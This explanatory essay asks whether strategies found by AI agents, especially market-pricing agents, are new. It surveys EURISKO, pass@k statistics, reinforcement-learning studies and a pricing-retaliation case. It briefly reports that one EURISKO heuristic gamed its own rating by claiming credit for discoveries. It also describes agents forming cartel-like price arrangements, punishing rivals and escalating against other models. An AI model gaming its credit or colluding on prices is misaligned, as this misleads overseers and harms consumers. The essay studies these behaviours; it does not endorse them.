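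A Q-learning seller with 15 prices and a one-round memory can only explore a fixed set of plans. Its designers set all 15^225 of them when they chose the size of its table. Claude Opus 5's supply deals in the Vending-Bench Arena look combinational, because wholesale trade and price agreements are both familiar and the model tied one to the other. Transformation is impossible in most of these markets because an agent cannot add to its list of actions. An agent with email, a browser and a bank account has more room, because it could propose a kind of contract that its designers had not thought of.

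Researchers have tested language models on a similar division between combining known skills and finding new approaches. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models much better at individual mathematical skills, but they usually failed when a problem required two of those skills together. On problems that needed a qualitatively different approach, accuracy stayed near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models could combine skills in programming, perhaps because a programmer can join two working modules without any new reasoning. The models still scored near zero when a problem needed a new type of solution.

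### EURISKO's fleets

EURISKO, a much older program, combined legal parts into something nobody expected. In the early 1980s, its creator, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, entered it in a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a science-fiction war game. Each player designs a fleet of starships on a budget of one trillion credits, and the fleets then fight. EURISKO consisted of rules of thumb, including rules for changing those rules, and it improved its designs by simulating battles.

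In 1981 EURISKO won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armed, which looked absurd to experienced players. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships, because a fleet could manoeuvre only as well as its slowest ship.

Every part of these fleets was in the rule book, so in Boden's terms EURISKO was exploring, though the fleets were new to the players. Lenat reviewed the program's results throughout the search, removing poor ideas and encouraging good ones. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. Checking that estimate would require a second search without Lenat's interventions and a fleet that Lenat designed without the program.

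EURISKO's own records could not settle the question either, because one of its rules of thumb earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of rules that had discovered valuable ideas.

### Novelty for a stated observer

The players and the rule book give different answers about the fleets because novelty depends on a comparison. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) build the comparison into a definition. They consider a system that produces a series of items, such as designs or strategies, and an observer who tries to predict each item from earlier ones. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable. If error(t, T) is the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, the two conditions are:

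- Novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with error(t, T′) > error(t, T).
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, error(t′, T) < error(t, T).

These conditions mean that an observer who stops learning will find later items harder and harder to predict, while one who keeps watching will predict them better. A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once the observer knows the picture is random, there is nothing more to learn. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level, meets both conditions for human experts. They could improve by studying its play, yet it kept finding ways to beat them.

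The emergence test of Ronald and colleagues also relied on an observer, so its result depended on who was observing. Hughes and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying what the observer has seen and how to measure the prediction error, so others can repeat the comparison. Two sellers whose prices repeat in a cycle are not open-ended, even if the first cycle was surprising, because an observer who has seen it can predict the rest.

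The definition applies to a continuing series, so it does not settle whether a single cartel or pricing rule is new. Hughes and colleagues argue that models trained on fixed data are not open-ended for an observer who can model that data. They add that a model could in principle keep recombining concepts if something outside it measured which combinations were valid. Profit could be a noisy measure of this in a market.

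### Counting attempts

To find out what was within a model's reach, researchers let it try the same problem many times. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k:

| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
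| 1% | 1% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 10% |

In practice, nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. With ten attempts and two successes, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%.

A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so it has some chance of writing any text, including a brilliant pricing plan. With unlimited attempts, the untrained model could produce any strategy, so a very small chance of producing one doesn't settle whether that strategy is new. A random Q-table could also contain any particular plan, with a chance of one in 15^225.

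Repeated failure doesn't prove that a strategy was out of reach either. A model with a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt would fail 1,024 times in a row about 5% of the time. If a training run includes a million attempts, a strategy with a 0.01% chance will turn up about 100 times, which may be enough for training to reinforce it. Anyone who claims that a strategy was out of reach needs to report the number of attempts.

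### Does training select skills or build them?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which had only been through pretraining, with versions that had also received rewards for correct answers. One base model with about 7 billion parameters produced these results on the mathematics problems that its trained version had practised on:

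| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training made the model four times as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved slightly fewer problems than before. The base model solved 23 of 30 competition problems, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model use its existing solutions more often and does not add new ones. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the base model's results, because Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its answers to 25 hard problems and found a valid solution for 24.

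A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. The stronger model could already produce those solutions, so they were new only to the model trained on them.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, object that if a base model can already solve most of the problems, training puts little pressure on it to learn anything new. They wrote 25 functions that change a piece of text, gave them meaningless names, and taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model what each one does. One removes vowels, another adds a reversed copy of the text to the end, and a third removes adjacent duplicate letters. Applied in that order, they turn "market" into "mrkt", then "mrkttkrm", then "mrktkrm".

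The researchers then rewarded the model for solving problems that combined two functions, and tested it on functions that it had learned individually but that were not used in this second stage. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on combinations of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. On combinations of five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Rewarding the model for single functions had almost no effect on its accuracy on combinations of three. The designers therefore supplied the individual functions and the reward for combining them, and the model learned how to combine them.

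Llama may not have learned this from nothing, since its pretraining data very likely included computer code with functions inside other functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this doubt in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on data they had generated. The data showed how to shorten strings of letters one replacement at a time. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The researchers then rewarded the model for reaching the right final letter, under a length limit too short for solving the hardest problems one replacement at a time. The model learned to go straight from "bae" to "a".

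The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each, whereas the trained model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplied the ingredients and reinforcement learning built the procedures. In their comparison, a model that only imitated its own successful answers also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Shortcuts thus arose by chance, and reinforcement learning kept the valid ones. Selecting useful steps is hard to separate from building procedures here, because repeatedly selecting small useful steps produced a method that the starting model practically never used.

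In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that their models developed no new methods. They taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards, or both, and then trained them on harder puzzles. Models taught both methods learned which puzzles suited which method and got at least 95% right. Those taught only one levelled off at about 50% to 60% and never developed the other method, although it would have earned them more reward.

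The two results probably differ because one required a bigger change to the old method than the other. A model can merge two neighbouring steps by accident, but reversing a whole method takes many changes that bring no reward until all of them are in place. Learning agents in simulated economies faced the same obstacle, but those that became merchants, carrying goods between regions, could discover buying, carrying and selling one at a time.

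Other work also suggests that the outcome depends on the skills a model starts with. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning created new combinations only in models that had mastered the basic skills. In other models, it only made existing solutions more frequent. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that more than a change in how often existing solutions appear is needed to explain all the gains. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but practising those skills separately may not be enough to perform the combined tasks. If this holds for markets, an agent that has practised whole negotiations is more likely to find new combinations than one that has practised writing emails and setting prices separately.

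The experiment closest to a market agent's work is in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026). Agents searched a small collection of texts to answer questions, some of which needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 of these two-step questions and the base agent solved 77. Zhai and colleagues regard this as a real expansion of what the agent can do, though the trained agent solved only five questions that the base agent didn't, and failed one that the base agent solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

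All these comparisons also depend on what researchers ask the untrained model to do. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, forced a base model to start its answers with the word "Alright", as its trained version did. Its accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. When they also used the trained model's word wherever the two models' choices differed, at about 4% of positions, the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain. A strategy that seems absent from an untrained model may therefore appear more often if its answers start with a different word.

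### A new proof and an old kind of cartel

These experiments used small models, and leading models have since gone much further. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

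Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so the proof cannot have been in Claude's training data. A language model can therefore help to reach results that its training text does not contain, even if it uses known techniques. The credit is again divided, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

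For markets, this means that a strategy can't be dismissed as a copy just because the model was trained on human text, though that does not make any particular strategy new. Training text describes cartels, so a model can propose a minimum price without discovering anything. Market strategies are also harder to check than proofs. Lean can reject every faulty step in a proof, whereas a bad pricing plan may make money through luck, and a good one may stop working when rivals adapt. Firms often keep their strategies secret, while mathematicians publish what they have proved, so it is harder to establish that a market strategy has no precedent.

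New behaviour is also harder to attribute to a single agent when agents respond to rivals. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) imagines governments relying on models that mostly play against other models. Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in a small number of scenarios, and calls the evidence anecdotal. The exercises suggested that such agents might exchange dozens of moves a day as they look for an advantage, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into it. Such an escalation could be new without being any agent's strategy, as when two pricing rules pushed the price of a book on Amazon to about $24 million. Researchers would need to test each agent separately to find out which, if any, had planned it.

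### Testing a market strategy for novelty

Together, the experiments suggest a procedure for a strategy that seems new:

1. List the actions, information and instructions that the agent was given, and define the strategy precisely.
2. Estimate how often the agent produces the strategy without the training or prompt in question, using a stated number of attempts and several wordings.
3. Remove suspected sources one at a time, and train or run the agent again.
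4. Change the market so that the strategy no longer pays, or so that a different version of it would.

Suppose a shop uses a language-model agent to price coffee and paper filters. The agent's developers trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulated market, against a rival that earns most of its profit from filters. Whenever the rival cuts its coffee price, the agent keeps its own coffee price the same and cuts its filter price. When the rival raises its coffee price back, the agent raises its filter price again. The owner believes the agent has invented a way to punish its rival.

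The agent can set two prices a day and see the rival's prices, but cannot send messages. Each price change is on its list of actions, so only the link between the rival's coffee price and the agent's filter price needs explaining. The researchers define the strategy as follows: the agent cuts its filter price by at least 10% within two days of the rival cutting its coffee price, then reverses the cut within two days of the coffee price recovering.

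Next, they force the coffee cut in 2,000 runs with the untrained model, divided among four differently worded prompts. The pattern appears in 4 runs, or 0.2%, compared with 1,200 of 2,000 for the trained agent. In another 2,000 runs without any coffee cut, the untrained model makes the same filter changes on the same days in 5 runs, so the 4 earlier matches look like coincidences. Training has made the pattern 300 times as common and linked it to what the rival does. Training could still reinforce the pattern, because 100,000 practice runs at the original rate would contain about 200 examples. Even if the pattern had never appeared in the 2,000 runs, its true rate could have been as high as about 0.15%.

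The prompt includes the advice to "consider the whole product range", which might have suggested the strategy. The researchers delete this advice, rename the products A and B, and train the agent again. They cannot remove knowledge of economics from a trained language model, but they can train a Q-learner from an empty table in the same market. If the Q-learner learns the same response, an agent can learn the strategy without text, although the language model may still have learned it from text.

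The agent might also be cutting filter prices to win back customers rather than to punish the rival, since people who come for cheap filters may buy coffee too. To separate these explanations, the researchers retrain the agent against a rival that sells no filters. Cutting filter prices would then not hurt the rival's filter sales, but it could still attract coffee drinkers. In another version, both shops also sell mugs, and the rival earns most of its profit from mugs. An agent that has learned to target the rival's profit should cut the price of mugs, while one with a fixed habit would keep cutting the price of filters.

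If the agent stops cutting filter prices in the first altered market and cuts mug prices in the second, the researchers have good evidence that it learned the strategy because of its effect on the rival. They can also call the strategy new compared with the prompt and with 2,000 attempts by the untrained model. But the strategy itself is not new, because economists have long described firms that compete in several markets and retaliate in the one where it hurts a rival most. The model's training text very likely included some of that work, so the strategy may not have been new to the agent either.
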